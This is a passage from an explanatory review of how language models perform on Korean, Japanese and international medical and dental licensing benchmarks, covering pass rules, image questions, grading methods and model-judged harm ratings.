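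The reasoning failures are more worrying for patients. In one question, a woman had tingling around her mouth and in her hands and feet three hours after thyroid surgery. All the models gave low calcium, a well-known complication of this surgery, as the likely cause and recommended an injection. But her calcium was only slightly low, she was breathing 29 times a minute, and her blood tests showed the effect of breathing too fast. The correct answer was to have her breathe into a rebreathing bag.

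Kweon and colleagues do not break the causes down by profession, so it isn't known how many of the dental errors were about the law. Such errors matter to a clinic but matter little to a patient with toothache, who needs correct clinical answers. *Large AI Models in Dental Healthcare* (2026), a review, summarises a separate study of 1,401 questions from the Korean dental examination, in which GPT-4o scored 81.1% and Gemini Advanced 76.6%. Both did worse in the clinical subjects than in the basic sciences.

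### Why American scores are a poor guide

Most claims about a model's medical ability rest on MedQA, a benchmark drawn from the US physicians' examination. Kweon and colleagues checked whether models that do well on MedQA also do well on the Korean benchmark, KorMedMCQA. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between MedQA and KorMedMCQA was 0.76, lower than the 0.93 between MedQA and MMLU-Pro, a test of general academic knowledge in English.

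A correlation of 0.76 is substantial, but a model's MedQA score can still be a poor guide to its score on the Korean papers. Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model from Microsoft, scored 70% on MedQA and 41% on the Korean papers, while EXAONE 3.0, a Korean model, scored 51% and 56%. Gains from training on English medical texts did not carry over to the Korean papers either. Meerkat-70B, a version of Llama-3-70B with such training, scored two points higher than Llama-3-70B on MedQA but three points lower in Korean dentistry.

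Kweon and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks represent distinct medical contexts, but language seems to account for much of the difference. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, compared four models on questions from Korean professional examinations and on a Korean translation of an American test. Scores on the two sets were fairly close in medicine but far apart in law. Most medical knowledge thus seems to be the same in both countries, and how much of it a model can use depends on its grasp of Korean.

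### Korean medicine and herbal pharmacy

Hong and colleagues made their comparison with KMMLU-Pro, their own benchmark of 2,822 questions from 14 professional licences, five of them in health care. The questions for physicians, pharmacists and dentists come from KorMedMCQA, so they are not independent evidence. The new health care questions are 288 for doctors of Korean medicine, who practise a tradition related to TCM, and 244 for herbal pharmacists, who prepare and dispense its remedies.

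The next table shows accuracy for ten models from 2024 and 2025. The last five are open-weight, and "thinking" means the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Physician | Pharmacist | Herbal pharmacist | Dentist | Doctor of Korean medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.67 | 94.10 | 95.49 | 88.39 | 83.33 |
| o3 | 94.67 | 92.99 | 91.39 | 87.96 | 77.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.67 | 94.10 | 92.62 | 82.80 | 80.21 |
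| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 92.67 | 93.36 | 93.03 | 84.09 | 76.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.33 | 94.46 | 92.21 | 81.51 | 70.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.67 | 92.99 | 94.67 | 81.29 | 79.51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.67 | 87.82 | 87.70 | 64.95 | 71.53 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 88.00 | 89.67 | 89.34 | 77.42 | 71.88 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, thinking | 87.33 | 88.56 | 83.61 | 68.60 | 75.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.67 | 81.18 | 73.36 | 58.49 | 52.08 |

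(The dental percentages do not fit the stated 252 questions. They would fit 465, so that column probably comes from a larger set.)

Models scored very differently on the exams for the two traditional professions. The stronger models all did about as well on herbal pharmacy as on ordinary pharmacy, but each of the first six models in the table scored lower on Korean medicine than on any other health licence. "Traditional medicine" is therefore too broad a category for a single score. The herbal pharmacy exam may be easier, but Hong and colleagues don't give the examinee averages needed to check this.

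The lead that Chinese models had on Taiwan's TCM exams carried over only partly to Korean medicine. DeepSeek V3 scored slightly higher there than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off, despite trailing it by 14 points across all 14 licences. But o1 and GPT-4.1 both scored higher in Korean medicine than DeepSeek R1, the best Chinese model.

### Reasoning models and the dental gap

KMMLU-Pro includes several models both with and without extended reasoning, which makes the effect of reasoning easier to isolate. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning counterpart of V3, scored 16 points higher than V3 in dentistry and eight points higher on the physicians' questions, so the gap between the two professions' scores fell from 20 points to 11. With extended reasoning, the gap fell from 12 points to 9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 14 to 11 for Qwen3-235B.

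In the smaller Qwen3 models, thinking mostly widened the gap between the dental and physicians' scores. Qwen3-8B gained eight points in dentistry but 16 on the physicians' questions, so its gap grew from 13 points to 21. Reasoning can only use facts the model has learned, and a small model has probably learned fewer dental facts. This would also fit o1-mini's poor dental score.

Herbal pharmacy gained little from reasoning. Claude's score rose by less than a point, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 84.84% to 81.56%. Hong and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning that they allowed these two models and found hardly any gain on this licence. (Their table of relative gains lists an improvement of 14% for Qwen3-32B, but it repeats the figure for Korean medicine.)

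Even the best reasoning models still had a dental gap, of eight points for o1 and seven for o3. Neither scored higher than the 88.66% that o1-preview had scored in dentistry on KorMedMCQA.

### Accuracy and passing

Hong and colleagues also checked which examinations each model would have passed. Most of the licences require at least 40% in every subject and an average of at least 60%, so a high score in one subject cannot make up for a score below 40% in another.

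This rule reversed the order of the two best models. Across all 2,822 questions, o1 scored 78.09% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scored 77.70%, but o1 passed ten of the 14 examinations and Claude passed twelve. Every model failed the examinations for judicial scriveners (who prepare legal documents) and public accountants. Claude passed the rest, including all five health licences. o1 also failed the bar examination, which has its own cut-off of about 54%, scoring 49% to Claude's 56%. It averaged well over 60% on all the remaining licences, so its fourth failure must have come from scoring below 40% in a single subject.

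The models o3-mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Maverick all scored above 85% overall on the pharmacists' questions but failed because they did not reach the minimum score in pharmacy law. For a clinic that wants help with regulations, the law result is more relevant than the overall score.

Passing is still a modest achievement, because the required average of 60% is 18 points below the average dental candidate's score on KorMedMCQA. Human candidates also have years of clinical training. Hong and colleagues left out images that they could not describe in words, as well as the written answers that some licences require at a later stage, so they did not test any model on a complete examination.

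### Scores of 2026 models

The best model now scores so close to full marks on the physicians' examination that the test can measure little further improvement. Choi and colleagues tested 51 models that can process images. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 98.5% of the text questions from 2022 and 99.3% of those from 2023 correctly. On 1,534 questions with images it scored 96.9%, compared with 83.7% for the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. The questions had been public for years, so contamination of the training data may have raised the scores, but a score a few points lower would still be far above the average examinee's.

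No comparable dental results for 2026 models appear to exist. Choi and colleagues tested only the physicians' papers because the other professions had so few image questions. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives only an overall KMMLU-Pro score for that Korean model. The score, 78.4%, is within a point of the best of the six models compared and almost the same as o1's a year earlier. Nine of the 14 licences are outside health care, so dentistry results could have improved greatly or not at all, and it is unknown whether the gap has closed.

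In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify the questions in three Korean benchmarks and the errors that three Korean models from 2026 made on them. About half of KMMLU-Pro's questions required only recalling a fact or rule. Across the three benchmarks, missing or mistaken knowledge caused 70% of the errors on recall questions. On questions that required applying a rule to a case, misapplied knowledge caused about as many errors as missing or mistaken knowledge. Kim and colleagues then wrote harder questions that drew on the same facts, and the models continued to misapply those facts even when the prompt supplied them. These results combine all subjects, but if dentistry is similar, access to a good dental textbook would correct many of a model's factual errors and far fewer of its errors in applying facts to patients.

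## Japan's ten national examinations: pass marks, images and misleading totals

The Taiwanese benchmark left out every question with an image, and Korea's dental examinations have few of them, but Japan's dental examination relies on images much more. *KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 11,588 questions from 50 Japanese licensing examinations, covering ten professions from 2020 to 2024. Images appear in 19.7% of the questions, and dentistry has the largest share. The team tested 33 models on text alone and 11 with the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the tested models, converted the scanned papers into data, and people checked samples of the result.

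*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor by a team that included two of the same researchers, tested 21 newer models on 12,484 questions from 11 professions. Its results, given as percentages, help to interpret the earlier figures.

### Pass marks and forbidden options

Liu and colleagues compared each model with the official pass criteria, which are more complicated than a single percentage. The physicians' examination has 400 questions. According to Seo (2022), in *National Licensure Examination for Medical Practitioners*, 100 of these are "essential" questions worth 200 points in total, of which candidates need 80%. The other 300 questions are worth one point each, and the pass mark for them depends on how well that year's candidates did. That mark was 209 in 2021 and 230 in 2024.

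Physicians can also fail by choosing "forbidden options", which Japan introduced in the 1990s to catch dangerous mistakes, such as those that lead directly to a patient's death or the permanent loss of an organ's function. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's results announcement for 2024, *第118回医師国家試験の合格発表*, lists a limit of three questions, so a candidate fails automatically on the fourth such choice, not the first, as Liu and colleagues write. The limit was the same in 2021, 2022 and 2025. The ministry's *第109回歯科医師国家試験の合格発表について* (2016) lists a similar limit of two for dentists, but their criteria for 2020 to 2024 no longer include one.

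Counting the forbidden options each model chose would measure harm, which ordinary accuracy does not. Liu and colleagues write that the rule lets them measure high-risk errors, but they report no such count. The data fields they describe don't mark which options are forbidden either, so it is unclear whether the rule was applied in deciding a "pass" on the physicians' examination.

### Turning totals into percentages

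Liu and colleagues report average total marks for each profession. GPT-4o averaged 508 in pharmacy, 433 in medicine, 327 in dentistry and 115 in what they call optometry. They write that pharmacy had the highest scores and that dentistry was consistently the lowest for all models, but dentistry has GPT-4o's third-highest total in their own table. These totals are hard to interpret without the maximum mark for each examination.

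The maximum score on the dental examination in 2024 was 553 points, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第117回歯科医師国家試験の合格発表について* (2024). It was 554 in 2020, 551 in 2021, 550 in 2022 and 549 in 2023. The physicians' maximum is normally 500. The pharmacists' examination has 345 questions, and every model's five-year total is an even number, which is consistent with two points per question and a maximum of 690. The "optometry" examination has 150 questions and the radiological technologists' examination has 200, with each question apparently worth one point. The percentages below are approximate because the ministry sometimes withdraws a question.

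| Examination | Maximum | GPT-4o, points | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 500 | 433 | 87% | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| "Optometry" | 150 | 115 | 77% | 74% | 60% | 45% |
| Pharmacist | 690 | 508 | 74% | 78% | 67% | 61% |
| Radiological technologist | 200 | 141 | 71% | 74% | 54% | 42% |
| Dentist | 551 | 327 | 59% | 57% | 55% | 50% |

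Pharmacy's totals were high because its maximum score was high. The statement that dentistry was the weakest of these five subjects holds for the two best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by more than ten percentage points. But Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally badly in dentistry and radiological technology, and Qwen2.5-72B did worse in both radiological technology and "optometry" than in dentistry.

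Part of the dental gap may come from a harder examination. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the lowest passing total was about ten percentage points lower in dentistry than in medicine. GPT-4o's scores in the two subjects were 27 percentage points apart, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4o also did worse than most dental candidates. Candidates must reach a minimum in each part, and these minimums added up to between 352 and 389 points, well above GPT-4o's average of 327. Between 61.6% and 66.1% of candidates passed each year.

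Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4o passed 70% of the examinations, which would be 35 of the 50. They also write that no model consistently reached the pass marks. Both can be true if GPT-4o failed the other 15. Dentistry accounts for four or five of these failures, since the reported spread of its yearly scores leaves room for at most one pass. The others are harder to place. GPT-4o's averages in the other four subjects in the table were well above the overall pass marks, so the failures probably came from the remaining five professions or from separate minimums such as the one for essential questions. (Another of their figures, 12 out of 33, is the number of models that passed at least one examination on text alone.)

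Newer models do much better. Xun and colleagues found that four models from 2025, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the main pass mark in each of 55 examinations. This only approximates passing, because they weighted all questions equally and left out the physician examination's extra rules on essential questions and forbidden options.

### "Optometry" means orthoptics

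The examination that Liu and colleagues call optometry is Japan's examination for orthoptists. They took all their exam papers from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, and Xun and colleagues list 11 ministry examinations, including one for orthoptists but none for optometrists. Takasaki's (2014) profile of the profession, *視能訓練士*, also gives its English name as "orthoptist". One question in the 2026 examination, published by the ministry, is about the field's English name and lists "orthoptics" and "optometry" as separate options.

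The work of Japanese orthoptists only partly overlaps with that of Taiwanese optometrists. Orthoptists work under a doctor's direction, according to *視能訓練士教育見直しの背景* (2021), a briefing on their education from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. They carry out eye tests and train patients whose eyes do not work together properly. Taiwan's optometry examination includes papers on contact lenses, dispensing and low vision.

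GPT-4o's 77% on the Japanese examination and GPT-4's 64% on the Taiwanese optometry questions do not show that models have improved in optometry, because the two results differ in profession, country and language as well as in model. The Japanese score is some evidence of knowledge that both professions need, such as the anatomy of the eye and the measurement of eyesight, but it is poor evidence of how well a model would advise someone about contact lenses.

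### Capable models with almost no marks

Some of the scores are too low to be credible measures of knowledge. Picking one option at random would get about 17% of the medicine questions right, but QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 2.4 points out of about 500 in medicine and 1.6 in dentistry. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary Alibaba model of the same size, averaged 353 and 264. GPT-3.5 averaged 11 points in medicine and scored zero in orthoptics in all five years.

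The prompt required models to return only an answer in a prescribed format. A reasoning model that writes out its working first breaks this instruction, so format failure is by far the most likely explanation for QwQ's scores. It probably also explains why six models scored zero, which Liu and colleagues describe as "zero correct answers".

As in Korea, format failures probably created false differences between the professions' scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, averaged 69 points in medicine, not far below the score expected from guessing, but 2 in nursing and 0 in midwifery.

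Xun and colleagues used a more tolerant grading program, which recognises circled numbers, common Japanese phrases for "the answer is", and the box that some reasoning models put around their final answer. The lowest overall score on text questions was 27.7%, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.1%.

### Whether the images matter

GPT-4o's totals hardly changed when it received the images, rising from 433 to 437 in medicine and from 327 to 329 in dentistry. Liu and colleagues conclude that visual information adds little, and note that the ranking of the models stayed the same. But a stable ranking doesn't show how much the images help, since every model could gain by the same amount.

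The text-only totals seem to include the image questions with their pictures missing. Recent physicians' examinations have about 114 questions with images, each worth at least one point, so GPT-4o could not have scored 433 on the remaining questions alone. Including the image questions makes the comparison fairer but spreads any effect of the images over the whole examination. In pharmacy, GPT-4o gained 18 points with the images, or about nine more correct answers. With roughly 86 image questions per examination, its accuracy on those questions would have risen by about 11 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 24 points in medicine and 18 in dentistry when it received the images, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal score variations" that Liu and colleagues describe.

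Xun and colleagues scored questions with and without images separately. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of five models in three professions. The last two models are open-weight.

| Model | Physician, text | Physician, images | Dentist, text | Dentist, images | Orthoptist, text | Orthoptist, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 69.3 | 93.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0 | 93.7 | 92.2 | 68.0 | 92.2 | 78.4 |
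| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.4 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 48.8 | 77.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.4 | 86.8 | 81.2 | 50.7 | 76.5 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.1 | 85.0 | 76.3 | 48.8 | 70.0 | 60.3 |

GPT-5 scored five points lower in dentistry than in medicine on text questions, and 23 points lower on questions with images. A text-only benchmark would therefore have missed most of its weakness in dentistry, where almost 44% of the questions include images. The open-weight models did worse in dentistry even on text questions, by 13 points for Qwen3.5-397B and 18 for Gemma 4. Their gap in orthoptics is at least as large. All these questions come from public examinations held between 2020 and 2025, so the models may have been trained on them, which could have raised their scores.

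The scoring rule may account for part of the dental gap. About 41% of the dental questions require more than one option, compared with 13% of the physicians' questions, and exact-match scoring makes such questions harder. But multiple answers can't be the main problem for GPT-5, which answered 94.6% of the pharmacists' questions correctly even though 47% of them require more than one option.

To measure how much the images helped, Xun and colleagues retested 20 models on the same questions with the images removed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 56.8%. Some of the fall came from refusals, which counted as wrong. Without the images, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions, usually with a note that the figure was missing. When the researchers told it to guess on those questions, it got 25% right, close to chance. Refusing was sensible, because a patient would be better off with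 that reply than with a confident guess. With refusals excluded, the images still added 17 points.

The benefit of including images varied greatly by profession. Averaged over the six proprietary models, it was 5.7 points in medicine, 8.0 in dentistry, 12.6 in orthoptics and 31.6 in pharmacy. Pharmacy questions often use charts and chemical structures, and the text doesn't repeat the information in them. The images in dentistry are mostly photographs, and Xun and colleagues suggest that the text accompanying photographs and scans usually contains enough information to answer the question.

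This explanation fits medicine well, where the proprietary models answered 81.8% of the image questions correctly without the images. It fits dentistry less well, because there they answered 49.2% correctly without the images and 57.2% with them, so the text was often insufficient and the images often didn't help. More likely, these models were poor at interpreting dental photographs or lacked the knowledge to use the information in them.

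## Dentistry beyond examinations: GlobalDentBench and the risk of harmful advice

Dentists have to work out what is wrong with a particular patient and plan treatment in the right order, rarely with a list of answers to choose from. Some mistakes cause the patient to lose a tooth. In *GlobalDentBench*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on patient cases as well as examination questions, and reported how much harm the models' advice could do.

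On average, the models scored 81.34% on multiple-choice questions, 64.53% on short written answers and 22.34% on cases. Nearly a third of their case answers counted as unsafe. How alarming the two case figures are depends a good deal on how the researchers arrived at them.

### Examinations, textbooks and case reports

GlobalDentBench has 8,978 questions in 14 dental disciplines. The 3,679 multiple-choice questions come from examinations in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 3,709 come from dental textbooks and require a short written answer. The remaining 1,590 are case questions, based on case reports (descriptions of the treatment of one or a few patients) that dental journals published between 2020 and 2025.

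Zhao and colleagues describe the benchmark as covering 88 countries and regions. Where a source's origin was unclear, they used its authors' affiliations. The examinations come from only six countries, so most of the 88 must have been counted because textbook or case-report authors are based there. For most of these places, the benchmark can't show whether a model knows the local rules.

Language models built most of the benchmark. They converted the documents to text, wrote questions and answers, checked them against the source and tried again up to three times if a check failed. Six dentists, with an average of 6.8 years of clinical experience, then reviewed every multiple-choice and short-answer question and accepted 99.98% of them. They also reviewed 523 of the case questions and accepted 96.78%. If the other 1,067 case questions are equally good, about 34 of them are faulty, which is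 too few to matter much. But the review was quick. The dentists spent 297 hours on the whole project, so they averaged at most a little over two minutes per reviewed question.

The 12 models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open-weight models. Most were new in early 2026, but Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 date from mid-2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, a macro average over the three question types, at 63.27%. GLM-5 scored highest among the open-weight models, at 56.43%.

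### How a case answer is marked

Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, marks each short answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. For each case question, a language model extracted five key points from the case report, and Gemini 3 Flash checks whether the answer covers each one. Each covered point earns 20 marks out of 100, with no half marks, so the mean of 22.34% means that answers covered about 1.1 of the five points on average.

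The paper's worked example went much better. It concerns a 66-year-old man who had had repeated abscesses and a dull ache at tooth 26, the upper left first molar, for three years. Antibiotics and several rounds of cleaning below the gum had not cured them. The tooth was loose and its nerve was dead. A pocket 14 mm deep had formed between the tooth and the gum, and X-rays showed damage there and at the tip of the root. The tooth also met the opposite teeth badly, and the man wore a poorly designed partial denture. The task was to give the diagnosis and the order of treatment.

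Gemini 3 Flash diagnosed a combined lesion, meaning gum disease together with an infection inside the tooth. Its plan began with adjusting the bite and removing or altering the denture. The dentist would then clean the root canals, leave a disinfecting dressing inside for at least two to four weeks, and fill them. Next, the dentist would wait two to three months, because pockets caused by a root infection often shrink after root canal treatment. If a pocket deeper than 6 mm remained, the dentist would open the gum, look for a vertical fracture of the root, and rebuild the lost bone with a graft under a membrane. Finally, the dentist would place a permanent filling and provide a new denture.

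The model judge, which was also Gemini 3 Flash, compared this plan with the five key points:

| Key point from the case report | What the model proposed | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| The dead nerve and the damage at the root tip confirmed an infection inside the tooth | The same conclusion | 20 |
| The 14 mm defect needed a bone graft and a membrane | The same treatment | 20 |
| A vertical root fracture was a possible cause until the tooth responded to root canal treatment | Looking for a fracture during gum surgery | 0 |
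| Two months of monitoring had to follow root canal treatment before gum surgery | A wait of two to three months | 20 |
| Long-term success required correcting the bite and replacing the denture | The same measures | 20 |

The total was 80, and the judge graded the answer as safe.

The model earned credit for the first key point by repeating findings from the question. The third key point is harder to defend, because the question doesn't mention a fracture and the tooth responded to treatment only after the events the question describes. Planning to look for a fracture was reasonable, but the model received no credit for it.

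If many cases have key points like this one, a low score partly reflects how the test was built. A case report records what happened to one patient, and a good dentist who hadn't read it might choose a different but acceptable treatment or leave out a detail the question didn't ask for.

The safety grades also suggest that a low case score does not always mean harmful advice. The mean score was 22.34, so at most 37% of the answers can have earned 60 marks or more, and at least 63% earned 40 or fewer. But the judge graded 69% of all answers as safe. At least 31% of the answers must therefore have missed three or more key points without containing anything the judge considered seriously harmful. The case score measures agreement with a published report, which is a stricter requirement than giving acceptable advice.

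The 81% and 22% scores are also on different scales. Guessing earns marks on multiple-choice questions but hardly any on cases, and short answers receive either full marks or none. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the questions' sources and difficulty as well as their format.

### Levels of reasoning and branches of dentistry

A second analysis sorted the questions by the reasoning they require. Level 1 questions require recall of established facts, level 2 questions require routine reasoning from a typical clinical picture, and level 3 questions require accounting for a patient's particular circumstances. The mean score fell from 74.01% at level 1 to 55.64% at level 2 and 35.71% at level 3. The best model at level 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 46.75%.

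These scores are again averages over question types, and level 1 probably contains few or no case questions. If cases made up a third of the level 1 average and scored 22%, the models would have needed almost full marks on everything else to reach 74%. The multiple-choice and short-answer scores average 72.9%, close to the level 1 score, and all three types average 56.1%, close to the level 2 score. Much of the drop from level 1 to level 2 could therefore come from adding cases to the average. The drop from level 2 to level 3 is better evidence that individual circumstances make questions harder for the models, if both levels contain all three types.

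The differences between disciplines were smaller. All 12 models scored highest on diseases of the lining of the mouth, with an average of 63.66%. This discipline is close to general medicine, as are the oral pathology questions on which GPT-4 did comparatively well in Taiwan. The average was lowest in orthodontics (50.59%), which deals with straightening teeth and correcting the bite. It was only slightly higher in children's dentistry (51.08%) and conventional prosthodontics (51.92%), which covers crowns, bridges and dentures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these three fields depend more on spatial relationships, a child's stage of development and long-term planning, which are hard to put into words.

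Dental radiology came third with 59.44%. This doesn't show that the models can read X-rays, because the benchmark's source documents were converted to text. A model trained on radiography textbooks may still misread a radiograph.

### Frequent harm and severe harm

Each answer to a case question also received one of three harm grades. S0 means safe or low-risk. S1 means harm that further treatment could correct, such as an avoidable complication or treatment steps in the wrong order. S2 means irreversible or life-threatening harm, such as the avoidable loss of a tooth, permanent nerve damage or a delay in treating cancer.

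Of the 19,080 answers, 26.50% received S1 and 4.51% received S2, so 31.01% counted as unsafe. The S2 group amounts to about 860 answers.

Orthodontics had the highest proportion of unsafe answers, at 44.30%, but only 2.19% of its answers were rated severe (S2). Conventional prosthodontics was similar, with 38.25% unsafe and 1.18% severe. A badly planned brace or denture often means extra appointments and expense and some discomfort, but a dentist can usually correct the plan.

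Severe errors were most common in the discipline covering patients' general health, drugs and safety, where 14.15% of answers were rated S2. For MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, the figure was 28.57%. Anaesthesia and medical emergencies averaged 8.93%, and children's dentistry 6.33%. In general health and drugs, at least 37% of the unsafe answers were severe, compared with about 5% in orthodontics. This is because S2 includes drug-related death of jawbone tissue and delayed treatment of severe infection, which typically result from overlooking a patient's medicines or general health.

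Some of these rates may rest on few cases. The published figures could come from as few as 63 cases in general health and drugs and 14 in anaesthesia and emergencies. The 1.04% unsafe rate in basic sciences and prevention could reflect one unsafe answer among the 12 models' replies to eight cases. The difference between orthodontics and drugs is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the smaller disciplines could easily change with a different set of cases.

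The share of unsafe answers also varied widely between models, from 15.97% to 45.85%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rates, and Grok-4, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-Flash had the highest. Accuracy was a poor guide to safety. Grok-4's overall score of 57.77% was higher than that of any open-weight model, yet it was among the three models with the most unsafe answers. Qwen3.5-Plus was one of the less accurate models but, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, was among the three with the fewest severe errors.

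A clinic choosing a model would therefore need both rates. Halving the number of reversible errors would greatly improve a model's total, but would not make the model less likely to give a patient dangerous advice about a blood thinner.

### Who assigned the harm grades

Gemini 3 Flash, not dentists, assigned the harm grades. Zhao and colleagues call their grading system "dentist-calibrated". Two dentists reviewed 300 of the model's verdicts on short answers and 1,500 on key points, and accepted 98.15% of them, but Zhao and colleagues report no such check of the harm grades. The 31.01% is therefore one model's estimate, and it is unknown how often a panel of dentists would agree with the grades behind it.

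Agreement on key points is weak evidence of agreement on harm. Deciding whether a plan might cause permanent damage takes much more clinical judgement than checking whether an answer mentions a bone graft. Most verdicts on key points must also have been negative, since a judge that marked every point as missing would have been right about 78% of the time.

The model judge may also have treated departures from the published case as dangerous. In the tooth 26 example, it based the safe grade partly on the answer's close match with the reference, though it also considered whether the plan broke any medical contraindications. A sound alternative treatment could therefore have received a worse grade than it deserved. It is just as possible that the judge graded harmful advice too leniently, for example because it lacked information about a drug interaction.

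Dentists could grade harm on this scale, though it would take a lot of work. For *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, Mysior, Mysior and colleagues (2026) had two dentists independently evaluate each of 2,700 answers. Having dentists check a few hundred of GlobalDentBench's harm grades, with extra weight on the severe ones, would have been enough to be useful.

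Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, was also one of the 12 models tested, and a model may score answers higher if they resemble its own. It came second overall with 61.59%, behind another Google model, and both were among the three with the fewest unsafe answers. The dentists' audit makes a large bias on key points unlikely, but the paper doesn't report agreement separately for the judge's own answers. GPT-5.4's low unsafe rate also suggests that the judge didn't simply favour Google's models. Kimi-K2.5's agreement with the dentists, 97.88%, was almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash's. Although Kimi-K2.5 was also one of the models tested, regrading all the answers with it would have shown how much the rankings depend on the judge.

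### Unusual patients and missing dentists

Journals tend to publish case reports about rare diseases, unexpected complications and difficult treatments that turned out well, rather than ordinary fillings. The models' 22.34% and their unsafe rate of 31.01% therefore come from unusual cases and probably overstate how much trouble a model would have with routine questions. They are more informative about the cases where a dentist is most likely to want a second opinion.

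No dentists answered the GlobalDentBench questions either, so the paper can't show whether 22% is poor, normal or good for someone working from a short written description.

Seo, Cheong and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Large Language Models for Endodontic Symptom Assessment and Treatment Planning*. They randomly selected 100 patients from the records of a dental hospital in Seoul, all with disease of the pulp (the soft tissue inside a tooth) or around the root tip. Twelve people diagnosed the patients from written notes, without seeing the X-ray images: three specialists in general dentistry, three residents in the same field, three residents in root canal treatment and three senior students. Four models received the same notes in late 2024. An experienced specialist who had seen the full records, including the X-rays, set the correct diagnosis.

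A full match earned two points and the right category of disease earned one. The specialists averaged 1.10 points, ChatGPT (version 4.0) 0.98 and the students 0.90. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from either human group. The other three models averaged between 0.68 and 0.77, significantly below the specialists.

Even specialists earned little more than half the available points when working from text. They also agreed with one another less than the students did, which suggests that many of the notes allowed more than one reasonable diagnosis. Dentists would probably lose many marks on GlobalDentBench's cases too, and the task may account for part of the models' apparent failure. The Seoul study used old models and covered only root canal disease, so its results can't be converted into a human score for GlobalDentBench.

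### Better results on examinations

Results on recent dental examinations are more favourable. Kim and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 on 642 questions, some with images, from the 2024 and 2025 Korean dental licensing examinations. They concluded that three of the four came close to human competence. About a year earlier, only two of 59 models had beaten the average dental candidate on KorMedMCQA.

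All four models did better on text than on images. They outperformed students in oral biology but did worse than students in dental radiology, which is a reason to be cautious about the high radiology score on GlobalDentBench.

Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, used a more specialised test, which American dentists training to specialise in gum disease take every year to measure their progress. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered between 78% and 87% of its 331 questions correctly. The examination's owner doesn't publish the trainees' average, so the models' scores can't be compared with it.

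The models did best in basic science, averaging 96.8% in biochemistry and physiology and 96.0% in microbiology and immunology. They averaged 74.8% in therapy and 71.0% in diagnosis. Claude had the highest total score but answered only 18 of the 29 diagnosis questions correctly. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few questions, but the pattern matches GlobalDentBench's finding that models are better at recall than at making decisions about patients.

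GPT-5 and Claude also had to rate their confidence in each answer as a percentage. These ratings hardly helped to identify wrong answers. A statistical model that used them to predict whether an answer was right identified at most 1.9% of the wrong ones.

That figure probably makes the confidence ratings look slightly worse than they were. Because about 85% of answers were correct, the usual cut-off predicts that nearly every answer is right. A stricter one would have caught more errors but raised more false alarms. However, Claude also scored poorly on a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, at 0.589, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When GPT-5 received the questions one at a time, higher confidence went with better accuracy, so its ratings were somewhat informative. Dhaimade and Henderson write that confidence was a significant predictor for all models, but their detailed results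 show a clear effect only for GPT-5 in this set-up.

The two models also had to cite sources. A specialist in gum disease checked whether each citation existed and supported the answer. For Claude, 5.59% of citations were hallucinated. For GPT-5, the share was 32.01% when it received one question at a time and 51.53% when it received the whole examination at once. Most of the hallucinated citations were seriously wrong. The paper's summary for general readers puts the share at nearly half for "these chatbots", but that is true only of GPT-5 when it received the whole examination at once. Across all three runs, the share was about 28%.

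Whether a citation was valid had no clear relation to whether the answer was right. A dentist who confirms that a reference exists has therefore learned little about the answer's accuracy unless the source supports the answer.

### Thirty questions and a score of 96.7%

The best result in recent dental testing comes from a very small test. *Evaluating Frontier Language Models on Clinician-Reviewed Dental Questions* (Teixeira Barbosa, Robles Cantero and Brizuela Velasco, 2026) tested eight models in June 2026 on 30 open-ended questions about gum disease, implants, drugs, links between oral and general health, and communication with patients. For each question, a gum specialist had listed what an answer must include and which errors it must avoid. An answer earned credit only if it met all of these requirements.

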